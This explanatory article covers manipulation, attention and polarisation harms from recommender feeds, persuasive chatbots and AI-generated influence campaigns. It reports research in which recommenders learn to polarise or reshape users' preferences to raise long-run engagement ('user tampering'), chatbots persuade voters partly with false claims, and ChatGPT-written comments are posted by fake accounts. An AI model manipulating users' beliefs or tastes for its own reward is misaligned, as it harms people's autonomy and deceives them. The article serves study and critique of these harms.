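# Manipulation, attention and polarisation harms from narrow AI systems

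## What are these harms, and why do they not require general intelligence?

Narrow AI systems can damage how people think and decide together by holding their attention longer than they want, changing their minds, or faking the opinions of others. A narrow AI system is one whose effect in a given case depends on a single skill, such as ranking posts or arguing a position, even if it has other skills. Most of the research concerns three kinds. Recommender systems choose and order the posts or videos in each user's feed, usually by predicting what the user will do. Chatbots are conversational programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from huge collections of human writing. Generative tools make text, images, audio or video on request, and some people use them to run influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert campaigns to shift public opinion.

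The most familiar example is the feed. In *Humane*, a talk from April 2019, the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris described someone who opens YouTube to watch one video and realises two hours later that they are still watching. Courts now deal with more serious harms. A Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, and a judge let the verdict stand in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). By July the companies were appealing the $6 million award, as KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported. Ranking is only part of such a design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications alongside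 the recommender system as features at issue.

For chatbots, the clearest case is an experiment that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans rated the candidates before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of that increase remained a month later.

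Fake accounts work differently, because the people running them don't need to argue with anyone. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Apparently fake accounts then posted the comments on X, next to links to genuine news stories. In an operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review, the operators posted a video smearing a Pakistani activist and generated hundreds of short comments in English and Urdu to make it seem that the video had a large and shocked audience.

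### Why one skill is enough

The YouTube feed has to predict which video will keep a viewer watching, which doesn't require understanding why. The comment writers needed a tool that could produce short, plausible remarks in two languages. Chatbots are harder to classify as narrow because today's chatbots are general-purpose models, and one that argues for a candidate can also plan a holiday or debug code, but their persuasive effect does not depend on that generality.

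The best evidence for this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models tried to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. One was a small open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). The researchers paired it with a second model that predicted, at each turn, which of at least twelve candidate replies would shift the person's opinion most. This raised the small model's average effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger system. The demonstration is imperfect because the predictor was itself an adapted GPT-4o, although it contributed only forecasts of belief change. Larger models did persuade better, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, so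 general ability may well help, but it is not required.

Tristan Harris gave the best-known version of this idea. He argued that people watch for the moment when machines surpass human strengths, and so miss an earlier moment, when technology overwhelms human weaknesses. Harris had been a magician as a child, and much of his argument rests on a comparison with magic. A magician need not be cleverer than the audience, only familiar with the limits of its attention. A platform gains that familiarity by building a predictive model of each user from clicks and viewing history, which Harris called a voodoo doll. It tests videos on the model and shows the person whichever one scores best. Competition keeps the practice going. In *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019), Harris told Axios that a company that reformed alone would lose to less scrupulous rivals.

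Harris seems right that nothing guarantees machines will match human strengths before they can exploit human weaknesses. But he also claimed that this ability to exploit weaknesses is at the root of addiction, polarisation, radicalisation and much else. That is an empirical claim, and his talk supports it mainly with striking examples. The evidence on chatbots fits it rather poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, while moral reframing and other psychologically informed techniques did worse than a bare request to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. One could reply that supplying facts also exploits a weakness, because the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and hardly anyone can check two dozen claims in a nine-minute conversation.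 Simon (2026) raises a different doubt in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, arguing that persuading people is comparatively easy and that the hard part is getting their attention in the first place.

Three human limits recur in these arguments: scarce attention, openness to persuasion, and loyalty to groups. Each kind of system can act on all three. The table lists how harm could occur, though the evidence is very uneven.

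| Human limit | Recommender system | Chatbot | Generative tools behind fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Picks the next item by predicting what will keep the user watching | Answers at once and gives the user a reason to reply | Fill comment sections cheaply, leaving less notice for real people |
| Persuadability | Determines which claims a user meets and how often | Supplies arguments and facts, true or false, that meet the user's own objections | Make a claim look widely held |
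| Group identity | Promotes posts that anger one group at another, if such posts draw replies | Argues for a party, or takes the user's side against outsiders | Pose as members of a group and speak in its name |

Group identity differs from the other two limits because a message can exploit it without convincing anyone. Klenk points out in *Rethinking Manipulation* that people often share false news to show which group they belong to. Researchers usually look for harm here in the form of affective polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political group rather than disagreement about policy. For example, two voters can hold nearly the same views on tax and still detest each other's parties.

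The largest worry is that these systems could damage a society's collective judgement, meaning its ability to form accurate shared beliefs and make sound joint decisions. Harm to individuals does not directly imply such damage. A million people could each lose an hour a day to their feeds without their society's judgement getting worse, and a modest shift in opinion could matter a great deal if it pushed everyone towards the same mistake. Some writers fear that damage to collective judgement could lead to catastrophe.

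### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, by fair or unfair means. Some philosophers use the word only for fair means. For example, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, use it for offering reasons that the other person can evaluate. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense, partly because a person or program told to change someone's mind will probably use both fair and unfair methods. Some methods, such as presenting only the true facts that support one side, fall between fair and unfair.

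Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of giving reasons the person can inspect. Susser and colleagues treat secrecy as its central feature. They define it as intentionally influencing a decision by exploiting a vulnerability in how the target decides, when the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying. A coercer, by contrast, openly removes every acceptable option but one. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. In one of their examples, an advertiser who places an advertisement for a psychiatrist on a health website is only informing people, but one who shows it to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst, is manipulating them. Susser and colleagues locate the basic harm in the decision process, so even manipulation for someone's own good harms that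 person by leaving them to act on reasons they never endorsed.

Not everyone accepts that manipulation must be hidden. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees exactly what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, but this explanation seems strained when the guilt trip succeeds. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. Klenk drops the requirement and considers influence manipulative when the aim of revealing reasons to the other person does not explain why the influencer chose that method.

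*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms meant to fit software. It identifies four criteria that any definition might draw on, but does not settle on a single definition.

- Incentives: influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. More exactly, one can draw a path of cause and effect that runs from the system's actions, through a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, to the reward.
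- Intent: one can understand the system as carrying out a reasoning or planning process about how its behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about a mind.
- Covertness: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change them.
- Harm: on one proposal, the person would have been better off on balance if the system had not acted.

A feed is a good test case because it has no intentions in the ordinary sense. Under the definition from Susser and colleagues, the intention would have to belong to the company's staff, who may have wanted more viewing time without choosing the trick that produced it. Carroll and colleagues mention a looser view from the philosopher Marcia Baron that fits better. It requires only that a manipulator have an aim and be reckless about the means.

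The criteria for manipulation, including incentive, intent and covertness, can be applied directly to the software. A feed trained to maximise total engagement over many weeks has an incentive to change its users, since a user who has acquired a habit yields more engagement later. An incentive alone does not show intent, because the system may never have learned to act on it. An infuriating post that reaches the top of a feed during random experimentation is there by accident. It would look more like planning if engineers changed how posts affect users and the retrained system altered its choices in a way that preserved its influence. The influence is easily covert because, although most people know that software ranks their feed, few know what it is optimising.

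Harm is the most contentious criterion. Showing that a feed left someone worse off requires a baseline for comparison, which could be posts in order of time, a random selection, a rival's ranking, or no platform at all. People also change without being manipulated, often for the better, as when a news feed keeps them informed. A feed could meet all four criteria without a mind behind it, but proving that a particular feed meets them requires access to the system and an agreed baseline, and outsiders rarely have either.

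Of the other two opening cases, the voter experiment was mostly open persuasion because, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. However, some of the chatbots' claims were false, and participants had no warning of which. The fake accounts were manipulative because they hid who was speaking and how many speakers there were. This would be true even if all their comments about electricity bills were accurate.

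### How researchers measure the effects

Most chatbot studies report their results in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 3 points typically means that people who had the conversation ended up, on average, 3 points closer to the chatbot's position than people who did not. These points measure strength of preference, so a shift does not necessarily change a vote. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 in their support for a candidate will probably vote as before, while someone who moves from 49 to 51 might change their vote. The chatbots' effects of 2 to 3 points are therefore not directly comparable to an estimate, cited by Vargiu and Nai, that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

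Two further reporting habits cause confusion. Relative figures sound larger than absolute ones. Hackenburg and colleagues report that instructing models to supply facts made them 27% more persuasive, which is a rise from 8.34 points to 10.60. Averages also depend on whose answers they include. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more in many cases, a figure that describes voters who began on the other side.

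Studies of affective polarisation often use a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers report the results in degrees, either as the rating of the opposing party or as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the opposing one.

To compare results across different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is the usual spread of answers in a population, and the conversion is a simple division:

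effect in SD = (average with the treatment − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

If thermometer ratings of warmth toward the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, an increase of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, this moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

How much to trust an effect depends on the kind of experiment behind it. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign paid participants a message or a conversation and question them afterwards, and often beforehand too. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them can be attributed to the treatment. Hackenburg and colleagues used this design, as did the voter study. Its weakness is that researchers pay participants for their attention. Outside the study, as Vargiu and Nai observe, people often choose whether to talk to a persuasive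 chatbot, they hear many competing messages, and they can ignore any of them.

A field experiment randomises people while they use a product in ordinary life. Researchers might change the ranking of posts for some users of a platform, leave it alone for others, and compare the two groups some weeks later. Distraction, habit and rival messages are all present, so the result is better evidence about real use. Such studies are harder to arrange, because outsiders need the company's permission to study a live system, and Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely give it when the findings might embarrass them. Field experiments also miss some effects that matter for collective judgement, because both groups live in the same society. If a platform's ranking changes how politicians campaign or what newspapers print, both groups are exposed to the same change, and comparing them will not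 detect it.

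## How can a recommender system come to work against its users?

A feed can work against its users even if no one at the company intends it to. Engineers set the software to favour posts that prompt actions such as likes and replies, which are an imperfect guide to what users would choose on reflection. A more speculative worry is that a system trained to raise engagement over months will learn to do so by changing people's tastes.

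### From candidate posts to a finished feed

X, formerly Twitter, offers the best public view of the process. In August 2026 it released much more of the code behind its default feed, including the numbers that set how much each user action counts, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces what that code does when a user asks for new posts. The first four steps below follow that account, and the fifth is common to recommender systems generally.

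1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it.
3. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score.
4. After some adjustments, it sorts the posts by score. X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, for example, and cuts an author's second post to 62.5% of its score. Fifty posts survive and 35 reach the feed.
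5. Engineers retrain the model on how people responded to the posts they saw.

The third step is the important one for this question. Written out, it is:

score = sum of (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The probabilities come from data. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the usual method, which represents each user and each item as a list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest version, the system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. A user at 0.9 for comedy and 0.1 for romance gets a prediction of 0.74 for a film at 0.8 and 0.2, and only 0.18 for a film at 0.1 and 0.9. (Real embeddings are longer and their numbers have no such labels.)

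The weights, by contrast, are human choices. On the large Chinese video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), the company's business goals determine them.

### How weights decide which post comes first

Suppose a user could see either a calm post explaining a new bus timetable or a hostile post mocking people who take the bus. The model predicts a 20% chance that the user will like the calm post and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For the hostile post, it predicts a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. It also predicts a 0.05% chance that the user will tap "not interested" on the calm post and a 0.2% chance on the hostile one. These probabilities are invented, but every weight below the table's first row comes from X or its predecessor.

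| Weights | Calm post | Hostile post | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like 1, reply 1 | 0.21 | 0.07 | Calm |
| Like 0.5, reply 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.24 | 0.43 | Hostile |
| Like 0.5, reply 5 (X, August 2026) | 0.15 | 0.17 | Hostile |
| Same, with "not interested" at −43 | 0.13 | 0.08 | Calm |

The predictions are the same in every row. The calm post's predicted chance of a like is 16 percentage points higher than the hostile post's, and its predicted chance of a reply is 2 points lower. If only those two actions count, the hostile post ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than eight times as much as a like. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists the 2023 weights, in which the ratio was 27 to 1. In August 2026 it was 10 to 1. Penalties can put the calm post back ahead. Social Media Today reports weights of −43 for "not interested", −59 for a mute and −234 for a report.

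The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take each action. After the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but the formula doesn't count past reports or likes. Rare actions also need large weights to affect the score at all. A copied link has a weight of 20, forty times that of a like, and could still contribute less to most posts' scores.

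A high weight on replies is a problem mainly because the formula counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one. In August 2026, after researchers published an audit of what X's feed promotes, the platform's former product chief, Nikita Bier, conceded that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). His post appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). X had known that angry replies were spreading such posts. Bier said that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

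The published code shows a smaller change than that phrase suggests. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts quadruples, from 5 to 20. This could still matter a good deal. If the calm post in the example came from such a friend, its score for likes and replies would double to 0.30 and easily beat a stranger's hostile post. But the hostile post's score would not fall, and a friend who posts provocations would get the same bonus. The order-of-magnitude figure is Bier's own, and Engadget's writer reported seeing no such improvement.

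X has kept adjusting the formula. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick examines the code that X released in early December 2026. The weight of a like has risen to 0.708, while a copied link and a reply between mutual followers each remain at 20. X now also labels posts that push people to reply and, according to its description of the label, predicted replies do not count towards these posts' ranking. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force, because the public code omits the last switch. Even if it is, a post that mocks bus passengers may escape the label, since it can draw angry replies without asking for any. Outsiders also cannot check whether X runs the published code.

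Facebook's best-known weights became public through a leak. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* summarises the Washington Post's analysis of internal documents, which traced changes over several years in the company's weights for emojis, videos and subject matter. The Post's article, *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), reported that from 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. The company cut the angry face's weight to zero in 2020. Both companies at some point rewarded a response that anger readily produces, and both later changed the formula.

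### What people click and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. Engagement data records revealed preferences. Someone may say they want to be asleep by midnight and then watch videos until two, and a system trained on viewing time learns only from the viewing.

People's stated preferences aren't necessarily their true ones. People describe themselves flatteringly, and many would never have asked for the things they turn out to enjoy. But clicks record impulses, which are a poor guide to what people will later be glad to have done. For example, someone may reply to a post they wish they had never seen.

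Clicks are unreliable evidence even of momentary taste. De Pasquale and colleagues describe several distortions. Users can respond only to what the system has shown them, so someone who never watches chess videos may dislike chess or may never have been shown a chess video. Items near the top of a list attract attention whatever their quality, and people copy others' reactions. A model that learns from such data partly learns the effects of its own earlier rankings.

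Platforms do collect some stated preferences, which can be added to the score. X sometimes places a survey in the feed, and Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* says choosing "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily changes the ranking of similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* praises the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, because it let users teach the system what they did not want, but says more explicit controls would be far better.

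Between August and December 2026, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72, but the weight on likes grew faster. As a result, one "not interested" offset about 79 likes in December, down from about 86 in August. The model also has no button press to learn from when someone dislikes a post but scrolls past it.

### When changing the user pays

Recommender systems also influence the behaviour they are later retrained on, which makes the situation less stable than if users' tastes stayed fixed. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated this loop for online shopping, starting from the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. As the recommenders retrained on their own results, individual customers bought a wider range of things, while demand across all customers concentrated on fewer popular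 items. Feedback therefore need not narrow each person's interests, although people often imagine that it does.

The worry is stronger for systems whose training rewards later engagement as well as the next click, because changing users can then increase the reward. Nothing in the loop described above is designed to change them. A two-period example shows the difference.

Suppose a user clicks on a documentary with probability 0.5 and on celebrity gossip with probability 0.4. Seeing gossip today gives the user a taste for it, so that tomorrow the probability of a click on gossip will be 0.8. Seeing a documentary changes nothing. A short-sighted system maximises expected clicks in the current period, so it shows a documentary on both days:

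0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 expected clicks

A far-sighted system maximises the total, so it accepts a worse first day:

0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 expected clicks

It will do this whenever it gives a click tomorrow more than a third of the weight of a click today. It only has to find, through trial or from past data, that gossip today goes with more clicks tomorrow, which requires no concept of taste.

The short-sighted system would also change the user's taste if gossip were the better choice on the first day, but only by accident. Foresight can also protect users. If gossip annoyed half of them into leaving before the second day, the total from showing gossip first would fall to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the far-sighted system would choose documentaries. A long horizon hurts users only when the change that raises the total is one they would not endorse.

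Three papers developed this worry. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system can improve its results either by predicting its users better or by changing the population it has to predict. It can change who uses the service or what they like. Designers usually want only better prediction, and they might hope to ensure this by rewarding the system for immediate results alone.

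Krueger and colleagues found that learners designed to optimise only immediate reward can still come to sacrifice it for later reward. They put such learners in a toy environment where giving up some reward now raises the reward at the next step. When they added an outer training process that ran several learners side by side and copied the more successful ones, learners emerged that made the sacrifice. In a simulated recommendation task, the outer process also increased the shifts in users and their interests.

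A company could create a similar outer process without noticing. Its ranking model might optimise only for the next click, but if staff test several versions for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they will favour any version that happens to instil profitable habits in users. Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between environments during training, so that no learner benefits from the changes it caused. A company could do the equivalent by reassigning users among the versions during the test.

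*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) studies recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose sequences of actions that earn the most reward over time. The paper defines "user tampering" as a recommender increasing its long-run reward by manipulating users' opinions or preferences through what it shows them. In the paper's simulation, the recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations and then earned more reward by catering to their polarised views. The researchers had designed the simulated users so that they could be polarised in this way. The result therefore shows that an ordinary learning method will find and exploit such a weakness if it exists, but not how far real users have it.

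Could a designer detect the problem before release? Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way. They train a model of users on records of past interactions and use it to estimate how people's preferences would move under a new recommender. They then compare that movement with a set of "safe shifts", such as the changes that would occur if the system did not interfere, and penalise the recommender for departing from it. Simplified, the new objective is:

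engagement − λ × distance from the safe shifts

The designer chooses the value of λ. In the gossip example, the system pushes the taste for gossip 0.4 above what it would otherwise have been, so the far-sighted plan is worth 1.2 − 0.4λ. This is less than the documentary plan's 1.0 once λ exceeds 0.5. In simulations, recommenders with such a penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

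The method seems promising, but the user model has to predict how people will respond to a recommender unlike those in the historical data, which is hard. Someone also has to decide which shifts are safe, and that again requires choosing a baseline. Without the recommender, people's tastes would still change in response to friends, advertising and rival apps, and it isn't clear that those changes deserve special protection.

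Users might also defend themselves by not clicking. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model an opinion as a weighted average of the person's original view, their recent views (or those of the people around them) and the content they click on. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the original view is 0, every recommendation is 1 and other people have no influence. A user who always clicks ends up at 0.5, halfway to the content, but drifts back to 0 if they stop clicking.

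Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that users can limit the drift in their opinions by clicking less whenever those opinions have moved too far, though friends who keep clicking may still influence them. The model assumes that people notice how far their views have moved, which is a strong assumption when the change is gradual.

### What has happened on a real platform

The evidence for user tampering and its remedies comes from theory and simulated users, partly because companies rarely let outsiders experiment on live feeds. Barlacchi and colleagues note that the experiments that do take place are short and hard to reproduce. It is also unclear how many feeds are designed to optimise for long-term results, as user tampering requires. De Pasquale and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning recommenders remain largely experimental and not yet in wide use. There are exceptions, such as the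 one in production at YouTube that Chen and colleagues (2019) described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*.

The field experiment by Luo and colleagues is valuable because it followed a real recommender for weeks after a small disturbance. The platform it studied has more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, it ran a campaign against late-night viewing, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling people to go to sleep. The company randomly selected 10% of its users, and if they opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a constant to the scores of the sleep videos until one had appeared in that user's feed. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

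Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the boosted group received a sleep video, against 2% of the others. The campaign backfired, and during that week the boosted group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall.

The increase also outlasted the campaign. Measured weekly, night use was 13.8% higher in the campaign week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the boost caused the increase.

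Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to retraining. They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The boost made it show them more, people watched, and the next update incorporated their response. The later feeds fit this explanation fairly well, since categories generally gained more if fans of celebrity videos already tended to see them. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations going to games was 3.9% larger than in the comparison group, while the share for anime was 2.5% larger and the share for books 2.4% smaller.

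People became more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, which suggests that the videos were better matched to them. If the celebrities had simply advertised celebrity content, the increase should have been especially large for the related videos people were shown. A general fondness for the app is not a good explanation either, because viewing of live streams, which are outside the feed that the campaign altered, did not change.

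This explanation still has weaknesses. The researchers could not observe the recommender's updates and inferred them from the feeds. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in share after the campaign, much less than games did, which fits poorly with the idea that the system learned that users liked celebrities. The theory also predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates point in that direction but are too imprecise to rule out no difference. The main effect is also surprisingly large, given that the boost altered at most one video in several hundred.

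If the retraining account is right, the experiment shows that a recommender can turn a campaign to reduce viewing into weeks of increased viewing, even without a long-term objective. It does not show user tampering, which would mean giving people new tastes. Luo and colleagues think the system found tastes people already had, but viewing data alone can hardly distinguish the two. The researchers also did not ask the people who stayed up later whether they were glad they had.

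## Do feeds take more attention than people want to give?

Many people say they spend more time on feeds than they want to. This complaint is often confused with two others, that heavy use weakens the ability to concentrate and that public attention now jumps faster and more shallowly between topics. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, someone might watch videos for an hour longer each night than they want to and still concentrate well at work.

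There is fairly strong evidence that many people use feeds more than they would like, but much weaker evidence that feeds damage concentration. Public attention seems to have sped up in several places, though feeds may not be the main reason.

### How design features act on habit and self-control

Economists split addiction into two parts, as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song explain in *Digital addiction* (2026). Habit formation means that using something today increases use later. A self-control problem means that people intend to use less in future and then fail to when the time comes. Each makes the other worse. Suppose temptation adds 20 minutes a day to what someone planned, and 30% of any excess carries over to the next day. (These numbers are invented.) The excess then settles at:

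20 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 29 minutes a day

Infinite scroll removes the bottom of the page, where a reader would otherwise have to decide whether to continue. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Both features favour the impulse to continue over any earlier plan to stop. Notifications give people who have put their phone away a reason to pick it up again, and each response strengthens the habit.

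Posts in a feed vary unpredictably in how rewarding they are. If most are dull but the next might be delightful, a dull post is no reason to stop. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025) describes a common proposal that such rewards act on the brain's dopamine system and so reinforce the habit of swiping. The proposal is plausible but has not been confirmed.

If these features exploit momentary temptation, a short delay should weaken their effect. People feel less tempted when deciding whether to use an app a few minutes from now, so their decision should be closer to what they planned. Allcott and colleagues built such a delay into an app that blocks other apps after a daily limit. Some participants could override the block at once, while others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes. The comparison was still under way in June 2026.

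Most experiments test whole apps, so researchers can't tell from them how much each feature contributes. Extra viewing also doesn't show whether people enjoy a feature or merely find it hard to resist. Allcott and colleagues want more research on this distinction, which matters for regulation and lawsuits.

### How much use people would rather avoid

The app came from a field experiment that the three economists ran in 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

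To test for habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the comparison group.

To test for self-control problems, they let a random group set daily limits on each app. The limits were optional, but 89% used them, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which people content with how much they scroll would have little reason to do.

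The researchers then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day. This is about twice the reduction that the limits produced. The limits would be expected to have a smaller effect because they were voluntary and participants consistently underestimated their future use, but the larger figure depends on the model.

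Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the opening survey, about 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

The sample was not representative, and reweighting it to match the national population raised the estimate. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, so a feature that people had to find in a settings menu would probably have a smaller effect. The experiment also predates much of the growth of short video and included nobody under 18.

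"Addiction" may not be the right word for this. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction. Symptom checklists can also be so broad that they include almost everyone. In this experiment, 84% of participants often or always showed at least one sign of moderate addiction, but one of those signs was checking the phone immediately on waking, which over 70% did.

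Allcott and colleagues answer that the economic definition of addiction requires only habit formation and self-control problems, both of which they measured. That is a good defence of the measurements, but the definition could also cover mild habits, such as eating too many biscuits. "Overuse" seems to describe most participants' experience better. Those losing more than 100 minutes a day may be closer to what clinicians mean by addiction, though the experiment did not include clinical diagnoses.

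People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

### Platforms that their own users would remove

Such estimates usually rest on how much people would need to be paid to leave a platform while everyone else stays. They can mislead if people stay partly because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students.

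The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first alone and then with the other participants at their university being asked to quit too. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants there to quit together. Students had a reason to be honest because they knew their answers could determine whether they later received a real offer.

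| Answers from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would value everyone quitting | 60% | 46% |
| Share who say they would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

The average user would want $55 to quit TikTok on their own but would pay $24 to have everyone quit, themselves included. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use something they wish did not exist. When they asked users in this position why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. Someone with perfect self-control could be caught in the same trap, and a time limit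 would not get them out of it.

The bottom two rows of the table are hard to reconcile. Judging by willingness to pay, more TikTok users than Instagram users would remove their platform, but when asked directly, far more Instagram users would prefer a world without theirs. This may be partly because a four-week break on one campus differs from an app never having existed. The size of the trap is therefore uncertain, particularly outside universities. Still, only 5% preferred a world without Maps, the comparison app, so the students weren't just complaining about technology in general.

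### What happens to wellbeing when people leave

People feel slightly better after leaving feeds, as we might expect if they overuse them. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two large randomised experiments from before the 2020 US election. People who deactivated Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 SD on an index of their emotional state, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd.

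People who left Instagram spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent much of theirs that way, according to NDTV's *36,000 people quit social media for six weeks*, so the experiments did not test life with less screen time. The 2020 experiment on overuse did reduce total use of the six apps, but its effects were also small. Wellbeing rose by 0.09 SD in the group that the researchers paid to cut down. The 0.04 SD rise in the group with time limits was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction, with no clear change in happiness, depression or anxiety.

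Sceptics can reasonably say that effects this small don't justify talk of a crisis. Allcott and colleagues respond that 0.09 SD is roughly 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy, and that their participants cut down for six weeks at most. The heaviest users may also gain more than the average. People who quit while their friends stay still miss out on what those friends do on the platform, so these experiments can't measure what would happen if everyone left.

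Complete abstinence may not be the best test. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their phones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, but four months later the benefits were stronger among those who had only cut down. This fits the idea that the harm comes from excessive use, although participants reported their own phone use, and such reports are unreliable.

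Studies without random assignment deserve less weight. The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) quotes psychologists who criticised a study of young adults for lacking it. Participants chose whether to take the break, and people who expect a break to help are probably more likely to take one.

### Whether heavy use weakens concentration

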